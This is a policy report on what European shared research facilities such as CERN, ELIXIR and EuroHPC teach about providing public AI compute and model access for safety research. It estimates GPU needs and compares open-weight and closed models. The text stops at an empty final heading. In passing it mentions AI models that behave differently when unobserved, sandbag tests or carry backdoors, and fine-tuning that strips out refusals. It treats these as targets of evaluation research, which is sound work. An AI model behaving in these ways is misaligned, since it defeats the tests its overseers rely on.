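# Lessons from European shared research infrastructures for public AI compute for safety research

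## Shared research infrastructures and public AI compute

A shared research infrastructure is scientific equipment or a scientific service that several states or institutions fund together and that researchers from all of them can use. Particle accelerators and large telescopes are familiar examples, but a set of databases or a supercomputer can also be one. European governments have run such facilities since the 1950s. Public AI compute is a newer idea. It consists of publicly funded processors for AI work that outside users can apply to use. The European Union and its member states now combine the two by jointly buying supercomputers and fitting them with AI chips. Researchers who study how AI systems could cause serious harm need this kind of computing, and few universities could buy much of it alone.

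States pool equipment mostly because of its cost. A country of two million people may have a few dozen physicists who need a large accelerator for a few weeks a year. The country could not afford to build one, and an accelerator within its budget would be too small to study the same questions. By paying a few per cent of the cost of a shared one, it gets a large instrument for a short time instead of a small one all year.

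Economists also argue for public funding of knowledge because it is a public good: nobody can be excluded from its benefits, and one person's use leaves no less for others. People who produce it therefore earn little from it directly and depend on outside support, often from governments. Nagar and Eaves (2025) apply this argument to AI chips in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*. They argue that universities now need AI processors to produce knowledge in many fields, but lack the budgets to buy enough of them or rent them in large numbers. The case for several states funding compute together also rests on knowledge crossing borders. Anyone in Lisbon can read what a lab in Ljubljana publishes, so a state that pays alone is also paying for its neighbours, whereas a joint budget shares the cost among those who benefit.

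Most of the relevant experience comes from seven European bodies. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs accelerators for physicists from its member states and many other countries. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) does its own life sciences research and opens its instruments and data services to outside biologists. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) builds and runs telescopes in Chile for astronomers from its member states. At the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble, visiting scientists use very bright X-rays to study materials and molecules. ELIXIR connects the national centres that maintain Europe's biological databases and software. The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE), which began in 2010, let researchers use supercomputers in other countries. The EU and participating states fund and share supercomputers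 through EuroHPC, an EU joint undertaking created in 2018.

A single-site research infrastructure keeps its main equipment in one place under one management, as CERN does. A distributed infrastructure leaves the equipment with separate hosts, which agree on common rules. When a small central office coordinates the national sites, as in ELIXIR, the arrangement is usually called hub and nodes. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) contrasts American public supercomputing, which grew up inside the Department of Energy's national laboratories, with a European approach that put more weight on networks, citing PRACE and EuroHPC as examples.

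Davies and Vipra use "public compute" loosely, for any scheme in which government funds give particular groups access to computing, including general-purpose supercomputers, clusters built specially for AI, networks of smaller centres, and vouchers that pay for time with a commercial cloud company. They list safety research among the uses that specially built AI clusters serve well. They think general-purpose machines may spread funding too thinly across different kinds of computing, and that vouchers may simply subsidise the companies that already dominate. They class EuroHPC as general-purpose, but since 2024 it has been adding AI Factories, which are AI centres around its supercomputers, and there were 19 by December 2025.

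### Processors, models and tests

Engineers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, which takes a great many simple calculations at once. Training and running AI models does too. Public facilities grant machine time in GPU hours, and one GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025) records an award to four startups of €1 million and 8 million GPU hours on the supercomputers LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Using 8 million GPU hours within a year would mean keeping more than 900 GPUs busy day and night.

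GPU hours don't account for chip speed, so an old GPU does less work in an hour than a new one. They also don't account for how many GPUs run together. A thousand GPUs for a week and nineteen GPUs for a year both come to about 168,000 GPU hours, but only the thousand can run a job that needs hundreds of chips at once. As with accelerators, a small share of a big machine can do things that a small machine cannot.

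The GPUs run models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on their parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and other people can use the model only on the developer's terms, usually through a paid online service.

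Black-box access means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, which is all most outsiders get with a closed model. With white-box access, a researcher can also inspect or change the model's internals, for example by reading the values it computes partway through an answer or by training it further to see whether a safeguard survives. Anyone with enough GPUs has white-box access to an open-weight model, but if a model is closed, its developer decides who gets that access.

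An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it acts differently when it seems to be unobserved. AI safety research is the wider study of how AI systems could do serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing aims their developers never intended, and of how to prevent it. Much evaluation needs only black-box access, but interpretability research needs white-box access because it tries to work out from a model's internals why it gives the answers it does.

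### How far public machines trail private ones

Chips differ in speed, so counting them fairly requires a common unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, uses the H100 equivalent. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines this unit as the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. The largest AI data centre by that measure is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents.

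| Site | Owner | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |
| Lux | US Department of Energy | under 150,000, from a 2025 forecast |
| El Capitan | US Department of Energy | under 50,000 |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC and Forschungszentrum Jülich | about 23,500 |

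JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is Europe's fastest supercomputer. Glenn Lockwood, whose website documents such systems, counts 23,536 GPUs in it. They belong to the same generation as the H100, so the count is close to the number of H100 equivalents. By that measure, Colossus 2 is more than sixty times as large. The gap in electrical power is similar. JUPITER drew 15.8 megawatts in the test recorded in TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, while Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives such rough estimates a four-in-five chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would still leave the power ratio above fifty.

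American public machines are bigger. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the largest known public AI supercomputer in May 2025. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman et al., 2025) puts it at less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2. Colossus then had about 200,000 H100 equivalents, so El Capitan had fewer than 50,000. In October 2025 the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory forecast that a new system, Lux, would have three times El Capitan's AI performance (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Lux went live in November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). If the forecast held, Lux is probably the largest public AI machine in the West, with about a tenth of the performance of Colossus 2 or less.

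The TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, could give a rosier view of public AI compute because it ranks machines on Linpack, a benchmark of the high-precision arithmetic that physical simulations need. All five leaders in November 2026 are in public centres: LineShine in Shenzhen, three machines in US national laboratories, then JUPITER, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). AI work can use lower-precision numbers, which the same chips process much faster. JUPITER reaches one exaflop (a quintillion calculations a second) on Linpack and more than 40 exaflops in AI applications, according to insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025). A high place in the TOP500 is therefore good evidence of strength in climate modelling, but little evidence of how a machine compares with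 Colossus 2, which is not among the five.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) finds that governments and universities' share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over that period, but private capacity grew by 2.7. The paper's database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's clusters, and companies publish less about their machines than public owners do, so the true shift may well be larger. Private ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

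When Germany inaugurated JUPITER in September 2025, the largest private site had about 300,000 H100 equivalents, some thirteen times as many. Fourteen months later, the largest private site had more than sixty times as many as JUPITER. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Governments are ordering bigger machines in response. The EU plans AI Gigafactories with about 100,000 AI processors each, and the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes a system called Solstice with 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. To match Colossus 2's current capacity, each of those GPUs would have to do the work of nearly fifteen H100s, and a Blackwell is much slower than that.

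The gap in ownership overstates the gap in access for anyone with money, because companies split their data centres among many jobs and customers, and a university can rent time in some of them. The difficulty is finding the money. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the main US scheme for giving academics AI computing, amounted to roughly 5,000 H100s for researchers across the whole country, which they judge too little for one year's needs. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run might use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years. Training a frontier model from scratch is therefore out of reach for any such scheme, but testing a model that somebody else has trained takes much less computing.

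### Access to machines and access to models

"Frontier access" for researchers may mean machine access, which is enough processors to run large experiments, or model access, which is permission to use or inspect the strongest models. A group can easily have one without the other. A university team that wins a million GPU hours on JUPITER can download an open-weight model, look inside it, retrain it and test it as often as it likes, but it cannot run a closed model, because the developer holds the parameters. If the team instead has a paid account with that developer, it needs hardly any GPUs, since the developer's machines do the computing. However, it gets only black-box access, under terms of use that may rule out the tests it wants to run. White-box work on a closed model requires both the developer's consent and enough computing power, quite possibly on the developer's own machines.

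European shared infrastructures offer more guidance on providing compute than on providing access to models. CERN's physicists have never had a comparable access problem, because their governments own the world's most powerful accelerator and each member state's subscription buys a share in it. In AI, companies own the best models. A consortium of states can buy GPUs with a joint budget, but it can get a closed model's parameters only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to provide them.

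So far governments have put most of their effort into infrastructure. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), classes 59 per cent of the state-backed AI projects that CNAS tracks worldwide as infrastructure, 32 per cent as efforts to develop or adapt models and 9 per cent as data projects. More infrastructure projects were announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The count has no separate category for agreements to examine somebody else's closed model. That may partly reflect how CNAS drew its boundaries, but the emphasis on building is still clear.

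Neither kind of access is much use on its own to a small state or a university group. If a country buys into a large cluster, its researchers may be able to study only the models that developers have chosen to release. If it spends the same money on paid accounts, they can query the strongest models but lack the computing to study a model's internals. Which arrangement would give them both at a price they can afford depends first on how much computing the research needs.

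## Estimating what safety and evaluation work needs

AI safety researchers use compute mostly for evaluations, interpretability, fine-tuning and training models from scratch. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a small amount of extra data, and researchers use it to study faults. They might check whether a few hundred harmful examples undo a model's refusals, or plant a hidden fault and see whether other people's tests catch it. Training a model from scratch lets researchers know exactly what data went into it.

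To fine-tune a model, a researcher needs either its parameters or a developer who will train it on the researcher's data. Training a model from scratch requires no one's consent, because the model doesn't exist yet.

Computing needs are harder to estimate because few researchers publish how much computing they used. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 6,000 conference papers on foundation models, which are large models that people build other applications on. About one paper in six gave the number of GPUs. For 140 papers, the team could compare the published number with the first author's survey response, and in 46 per cent of cases the author reported using more GPUs than the paper listed. Experiments left out of the papers probably explain some of the difference.

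The alternative is to estimate compute needs from the size of the model and the amount of text it has to process. The model's size determines the minimum number of GPUs, and the amount of text determines how long they run.

### How many GPUs a model needs

A GPU computes quickly only on numbers in its own memory, so a group needs enough GPUs to hold all of a model's parameters at once. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Each GPU in JUPITER has 96 GB, so holding the parameters takes at least eleven GPUs. The model also needs working memory, mainly for its record of the text it has processed so far, which grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations the model handles at once. Sixteen GPUs would therefore be a sensible request.

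The leading open-weight models are now this size or larger. The largest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters at eight bits (one byte) each. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. The French company Mistral released a one-trillion-parameter model in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

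| Model | Parameters | 96 GB GPUs needed to hold it, at one byte per parameter | 96 GB GPUs needed to fine-tune every parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 30 | 467 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 12 | 184 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 11 | 167 |

Fine-tuning every parameter takes much more memory than running the model because the usual method stores sixteen bytes per parameter: a two-byte working copy, a two-byte gradient (which way to adjust the parameter, and how strongly), a four-byte precise copy and two four-byte running averages of past gradients. Researchers can avoid most of this by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters, which brings the memory needed closer to that of running the model. This is good enough for many studies, although it may understate what someone with a bigger cluster could do to the same model.

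Groups can also round each parameter to half a byte, which would let Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on fifteen GPUs. The rounded model behaves slightly differently from the original, which matters more for studying its internals than for using it to write code. Even with such methods, a group with four GPUs cannot run Kimi K3.1 Pro at a usable speed, however long it is willing to wait.

### How many hours the work takes

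The largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which send each token (a word or part of a word) through a small part of the network. Memory needs depend on all of a model's parameters, but the amount of arithmetic depends only on the active ones. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Each active parameter requires roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 10¹¹ operations.

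An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in AI training, and 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable guess at what it achieves in a large run. An evaluation with 1,000 tasks, ten attempts per task and 100,000 tokens per attempt generates a billion tokens, which takes about 10²⁰ operations, or 70 GPU hours at that rate. Generating text is less efficient than training, because the model writes one token at a time and the GPU spends much of its time waiting for memory. If it runs at a tenth of the training rate, the evaluation takes about 700 GPU hours, or just under two days on sixteen GPUs. These inputs are illustrative, and an agent that reads through large files would need more, but for an evaluation like this, getting sixteen GPUs at the same time is likely to be a bigger problem than the total number of hours.

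Interpretability research can use even less GPU time but a great deal of storage. In a model with 60 layers, each passing on 7,000 two-byte numbers per token, saving every layer's output takes about 840 kilobytes per token. Recording 100 million tokens fills 84 TB, although the model can process that much text in well under 100 GPU hours. A facility that grants only GPU hours could not support such a project.

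Larger projects combine these steps. A team that fine-tunes a model in fifty different ways and runs the 700-hour evaluation on each version would need 35,000 GPU hours for the evaluations. If each fine-tuning run takes 300 GPU hours, the total is 50,000. That would take about 33 days on 64 GPUs and 17 months on four, even if the model fitted in the memory of four GPUs. JUPITER provides 50,000 GPU hours in little more than two hours, so one per cent of its time over a year would cover about forty such projects.

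Training a model from scratch takes far more compute. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one GPU does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 69 million GPU hours, or a month on 100,000 GPUs. The same run would take about four months on all of JUPITER's GPUs and 19 months on the roughly 5,000 H100s of the US research pilot.

Many strong models take much less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4 million GPU hours at the same rate. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, or nearly 350 million GPU hours, but labels that figure speculative.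 Mistral Large 4 has the best record of the hardware used. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell GPUs, or about 5.8 million GPU hours.

JUPITER has nearly six times as many GPUs as that, though of an older generation. A consortium of states could plausibly train a model of Mistral's class on a machine that Europe already owns, if it were willing to reserve a large part of it for months. The total compute needed would be higher than the GPU hours for the final run, which exclude earlier experiments and failed attempts.

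| Kind of work | GPUs needed at once | GPU hours | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a closed model | None of the researchers' own | None of their own | Black-box |
| Evaluating an open-weight model of a trillion parameters | 11 or more | Hundreds to thousands | Download |
| Interpretability on the same model | 11 or more, and tens of terabytes of storage | Tens to thousands | White-box |
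| Fine-tuning with a few added parameters | 11 or more | Hundreds per version | White-box, or a developer's fine-tuning service |
| Fine-tuning every parameter | 167 or more | Hundreds to thousands per version | White-box |
| Training a trillion-parameter model | Thousands | Around 4 to 6 million | None needed |
| Training with 10²⁶ operations | Tens of thousands | About 69 million | None needed |

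### What university groups have

Most university groups fall below the second row of that table. Hao and colleagues found that the accepted papers in their sample used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Each year, roughly half or more of the projects reported by the 229 first authors who answered their survey used one to four GPUs. Only pretraining studies, which cover the first and largest stage of training a model, used significantly more GPUs than the others.

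The survey also gives a median project length of 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for that long would provide about 12,000 GPU hours, which JUPITER supplies in half an hour. Since no group keeps its GPUs busy all the time, a typical project probably used less.

These numbers describe papers from 2022 to 2024, and the other survey evidence is just as old. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. More recent data suggest that access to mid-range computing power has improved. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analyses the GPUs reported in 13,921 papers from three leading language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Reported computing power grew, mainly because groups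 got newer chips and medium-sized sets of GPUs, but a small share of papers accounted for much of the total.

All this evidence measures what researchers used, which is a poor guide to what they would do with more compute. Someone with four GPUs doesn't plan a study that needs thirty, and a project dropped for lack of hardware never becomes a paper. Hao and colleagues also recruited through university mailing lists and social media, and accepted only authors with a finished, publicly available paper. Their four-GPU median is best read as a sign of scarcity, and a public facility that sized its grants to match would reproduce that scarcity.

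A fair objection to large grants, however, is that many good ideas may need few GPUs, in which case a facility might do better with hundreds of small grants than with a few big ones. In the analysis of 13,921 papers, computing power was positively linked to citations but explained little of the difference between papers. The objection applies only partly to safety work, because citations are a poor measure of whether a paper helped anyone find a dangerous fault, and even a clever idea about Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about thirty GPUs. Small grants would therefore suit this work best if they limited the hours and still provided enough GPUs. This is why EuroHPC's access modes, which set the size and length of its grants, matter.

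### Three levels of access to closed models

More GPUs do not give evaluators access to closed models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access that a developer might give outside evaluators. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time. For model access, the paper adds a grey-box category between black-box and white-box, in which evaluators can see or change some of the model's internals but not all.

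| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it before release, read its written reasoning, switch off safety filters, and test versions from partway through training or without training to refuse harmful requests | The main facts: topics left out of the training data, standing instructions, a list of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
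| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune it on their own data, see the probability of each word it writes and control how it picks words | Also how the developer ran its own evaluations | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and alter its internal values, fine-tune it towards any goal they define and examine the safety filters directly | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 working days |

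AL1 is enough for ordinary evaluations. It is better than a paying customer's access because the safety filters on a commercial service can hide what the model can do. But evaluators still learn about the model only by sampling its answers, which is a slow way to find rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 attempts, they need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

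At AL2 they can shorten that search, because word probabilities show how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer, even if it never gives that answer in the test. AL2 also covers most fine-tuning studies, such as tests of whether extra training brings out a hidden ability. Interpretability needs AL3, as do attacks that change a model's internal values directly, which can expose behaviour that questioning cannot bring out.

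Charnock and colleagues link the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. In their reading, AL1 is the minimum, AL2 is the current state of the art and AL3 goes beyond it. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about what companies currently allow. Evaluators often get less time than even AL1 provides. For example, external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

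At every level of access, the model can stay on the developer's servers, so public compute is most useful before the test. A team with 20 working days has too little time to spend ten of them fixing its software, but it can build and debug its tests in advance on an open-weight model. Whether and how evaluators get access to the developer's model depends on negotiation and law.

### Whether open-weight models are enough

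Researchers can do every kind of work in the table on open-weight models without asking a developer. If those models were good enough, a consortium of states could do without closed models and spend its whole budget on GPUs. Much of the field already works this way. Hao and colleagues found that the models researchers used most often were from Meta's open-weight Llama family.

The case is strongest for questions about open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot later withdraw it. A researcher who tests how much extra training it takes to make Kimi K3.1 Pro help with a cyberattack is studying a real danger on the model that poses it.

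For questions about the frontier, the answer depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked up when a closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete.

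Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The post was published some time after January 2025, so its figures may be out of date. The difference is still a reason for caution about public benchmarks, because their questions can leak into training data and inflate scores. Safety evaluators would have most reason to trust the private tests and to care about hacking, and the gap on both is wider than the headline figure.

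All these comparisons also cover only public models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic published results in December 2026 for three unreleased internal models, and the November one scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. The lag behind developers' internal models is longer than any of these figures.

The lag is even longer for a small group, because the best open-weight model may not fit on its machine. Four GPUs with 96 GB each can hold Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in July 2025. On Epoch AI's index it scores slightly below o3, a closed model that OpenAI released in April 2025. A group that still relied on it in December 2026 would be studying abilities that closed models had twenty months earlier. There may well be better models of that size by now. But access to thirty GPUs would close most of that gap, which is a strong argument for sharing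 large machines.

If an open-weight model can complete a dangerous task, stronger closed models probably can too, at least with their safety filters off. An open-weight model's failure is weak evidence about a closed model several months ahead. The gap also grows while research is under way, so a study of the median length, 123 days, that starts with a model 93 days behind will end with one about seven months behind, unless the team switches models partway through.

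Methods probably carry over from open-weight to closed models better than measurements do. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box techniques have helped find harmful behaviour, weaknesses and signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in open-weight models. Techniques that work on several open-weight models are likely to work on closed models of similar design, but they also report that no external evaluator had tried white-box techniques on a closed model as of January 2026.

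Studying a substitute model cannot answer some questions. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is specific to one model, so testing another will not find it. Much of a closed model's protection also comes from separate filters that screen what users ask and what the model replies, and researchers cannot test those filters by studying a substitute such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Developers of open-weight models release the finished parameters but seldom a full account of how they produced them. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. With only the finished parameters, a researcher often cannot tell whether a fault came from pretraining or from the later stage of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes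 that later stage as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless.

Public compute can fill that gap. Mozilla notes that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Researchers anywhere can trace a fault in such a model back to the data that caused it, or change the data and train a smaller version to see whether the fault goes away. For this research, a weaker model released with its data and training code can be worth more than a stronger one released without them.

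## Choosing between one site, a hub with nodes, and a network of machines

Most safety work needs between eleven and a few hundred GPUs at once, and only training a large model from scratch needs thousands. European states could provide these GPUs from one very large centre or from dozens of smaller ones. Their existing research infrastructures use both arrangements, sometimes within one organisation. The choice has depended mainly on whether scientists could split the work into parts that run separately.

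### CERN and its computing grid

CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is a ring 27 kilometres around in which magnets steer two beams of protons into each other. The energy of a collision depends on the size of the ring and the strength of the magnets. With the same magnets, a ring half the size reaches half the energy, and two small rings cannot combine their energies. Before protons enter the LHC, they pass through a chain of smaller accelerators, one of which dates from 1959. CERN has a further reason to stay in one place because its new machines can reuse old ones.

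CERN's physicists are far less concentrated than its machine. Around 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries work on CERN's experiments, while CERN itself employs about 2,500 people (Frazier 2024, *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*). Most of the researchers are still employed by their home universities. They form a collaboration around each big detector. A university that joins one typically builds a piece of the detector in its own workshop, sends people to Geneva to help run it, and gets the data in return.

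Analysing the data is a different sort of problem because each collision can be studied separately. Bunches of protons cross inside a detector up to 40 million times a second, and filters keep a few thousand of those crossings each second for study. A thousand computers can divide a billion collisions among them and exchange no data until they add up the results.

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid takes advantage of this by spreading the processing over tiers of data centres. CERN's own centre, Tier 0, stores the original recordings and processes them first. Tier 1 consists of just over a dozen large national centres, which together hold a second copy of the recordings and reprocess the data when the software improves. Tier 2 consists of about 150 smaller centres, mostly at universities, which run simulations and the physicists' own analyses. Frazier counts 170 data centres in 36 countries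 in the whole grid.

Each year the experiments estimate how much processing and storage they will need, a panel of referees checks the estimates, and the national centres pledge capacity towards the total. The centres still own their hardware. A physicist submits a job to the grid as a whole, and software usually sends it to a centre that already has the right data, because moving the job is much easier than moving the data. The pledges are made under a memorandum that is not legally binding, so the system depends on national funders honouring them. The funders have an incentive to do so because the money buys computers for their own universities and trains their own staff.

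### EMBL and ELIXIR

European governments set up EMBL in 1974, partly on the example of CERN, which Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes as an explicit inspiration for the design of organisations in molecular biology and astronomy. But biology has no equivalent of the LHC. EMBL's main laboratory is in Heidelberg, where research groups share microscopes and other equipment, and it has five smaller sites in other cities. Two of these are beside machines that EMBL does not own, one at a German accelerator centre in Hamburg that produces X-rays and the other next to the ESRF in Grenoble. Another site, the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge, maintains many of the world's main public databases of genes and proteins.

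ELIXIR, which began work in 2013, has a small hub on the same campus as that institute and nodes in more than twenty countries. Each node is a group of national institutes that signs an agreement with the hub and offers particular services, such as a protein database or a training course. The hub coordinates common technical standards and a shared login, pays for some joint projects, and keeps a list of the databases whose loss would hurt biologists most. It has no large research staff and owns none of the national databases.

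Biologists had good reasons not to merge their databases in one place. The databases developed in different countries around people who knew the subject, and anyone can copy a public database cheaply, so a single location would have added little. Hospitals also often cannot send patients' genomes abroad, so ELIXIR nodes have helped to build an archive in which each country keeps its own genomes and researchers elsewhere can learn that they exist and apply to use them.

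Closed AI models pose a problem similar to that of patients' genomes, because the models' parameters usually have to stay with the developer. An ELIXIR-style hub for safety research would not need to hold any models. Its staff could maintain shared tests, fix the software versions that every node uses, and deal with developers on behalf of groups too small to get an answer alone. But a hub that owns no equipment can only offer what its nodes are willing to provide.

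### PRACE, EuroHPC and the AI Factories

PRACE had this weakness too. A few countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, offered time on their largest national supercomputers, and a single European panel judged applications on scientific merit. A chemist in Portugal could win time on a German machine even though Portugal owned no part of it. But the hosts owned the machines and decided how much time to offer.

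EuroHPC keeps the common application system but changes who owns the machines. The EU pays part of the price of each machine and receives a matching share of its time, while a national computing centre houses and runs it. The machines are in many countries, including Finland, Italy, Spain, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Bulgaria, and the largest is JUPITER in Germany. A second machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

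Most supercomputer users can do their work on any sufficiently large machine, whereas a particle physicist needs a particular collider. States therefore had little technical reason to put all their supercomputers in one place. Spreading them out gives each host skilled staff and a local user community, and electricity is easier to find in several places than in one. Some states have still chosen to share a machine. About ten countries, including Estonia and Iceland, share LUMI in northern Finland, where power is cheap and the climate helps with cooling.

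The AI Factories add support staff, data services and newer AI chips to this network. Thirteen other countries, including Latvia and Malta, host AI Factory Antennas, national offices that help local users and connect them to a partner Factory's machine. A small state can therefore have its own experts without its own supercomputer, much as a university can belong to a CERN collaboration without an accelerator.

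Governments can now also connect machines they bought alone to the EuroHPC network. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a national machine can earn a EuroHPC seal if it performs at least as well as one of the established EuroHPC supercomputers. EuroHPC then links it to the others, and its owner may offer some of its computing time to users from elsewhere.

Despite these links, EuroHPC is still a collection of separate computers. A researcher who wins time on two of them has two allocations with separate queues and end dates, and often needs two versions of the software because the hardware can differ. LUMI has AMD GPUs, for example, and JUPITER has NVIDIA GPUs. The separation matters if the project needs both machines to work on the same thing at the same time.

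### Which AI work can be split

Training is hard to split into independent pieces because each GPU can't continue until it has results from the others. Each GPU processes part of a batch of text and computes how to adjust the model's parameters. The GPUs then average their adjustments, update the model and start on the next batch. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the adjustments come to 2 terabytes per update, and a long run makes hundreds of thousands of updates.

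Dedicated cables inside a data centre can move that much data within seconds, but ordinary connections between sites are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, in the usual way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. At 10 gigabits per second, a good connection for an institution, the same calculation gives about 30 years.

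Like collisions, evaluation attempts can be processed independently, so an evaluation with 1,000 tasks and ten attempts at each can be split into 10,000 separate jobs. Each site needs a copy of the model, and a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over the same 10-gigabit link. The model's billion tokens of output come to roughly 4 gigabytes of text, which takes a few seconds to send back.

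In INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025, more than 800 separate nodes ran a model to produce worked answers, and other machines used the answers to train it. Producing the answers took four times as much computing as the training. Evaluations use the same kind of computing as producing answers, so the run is good evidence that a scattered network can carry out evaluations on a large scale.

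The comparison with the LHC grid is limited because an ordinary computer can process a collision, whereas an evaluation job needs enough closely linked GPUs to hold the whole model. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about thirty, so a hundred universities with four GPUs each could not evaluate it together. A consortium that wants its nodes to be useful for safety work should give each one at least a few dozen linked GPUs, even if that means having fewer nodes.

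Interpretability research is also easy to divide into projects, but each project should stay in one place because its data can be slow to move. The example with 100 million tokens produced 84 terabytes of recorded values, which would take about 19 hours to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. It makes more sense to run the analysis where the data is, as the LHC grid does.

Different sites may also get slightly different scores from the same model, because they use different chips, software or rounding. Physicists deal with this by running the same approved software everywhere. Safety researchers would need a similar rule before they could combine results from several sites, and would probably need to repeat some runs at more than one site to check that it works.

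### Training across distant sites

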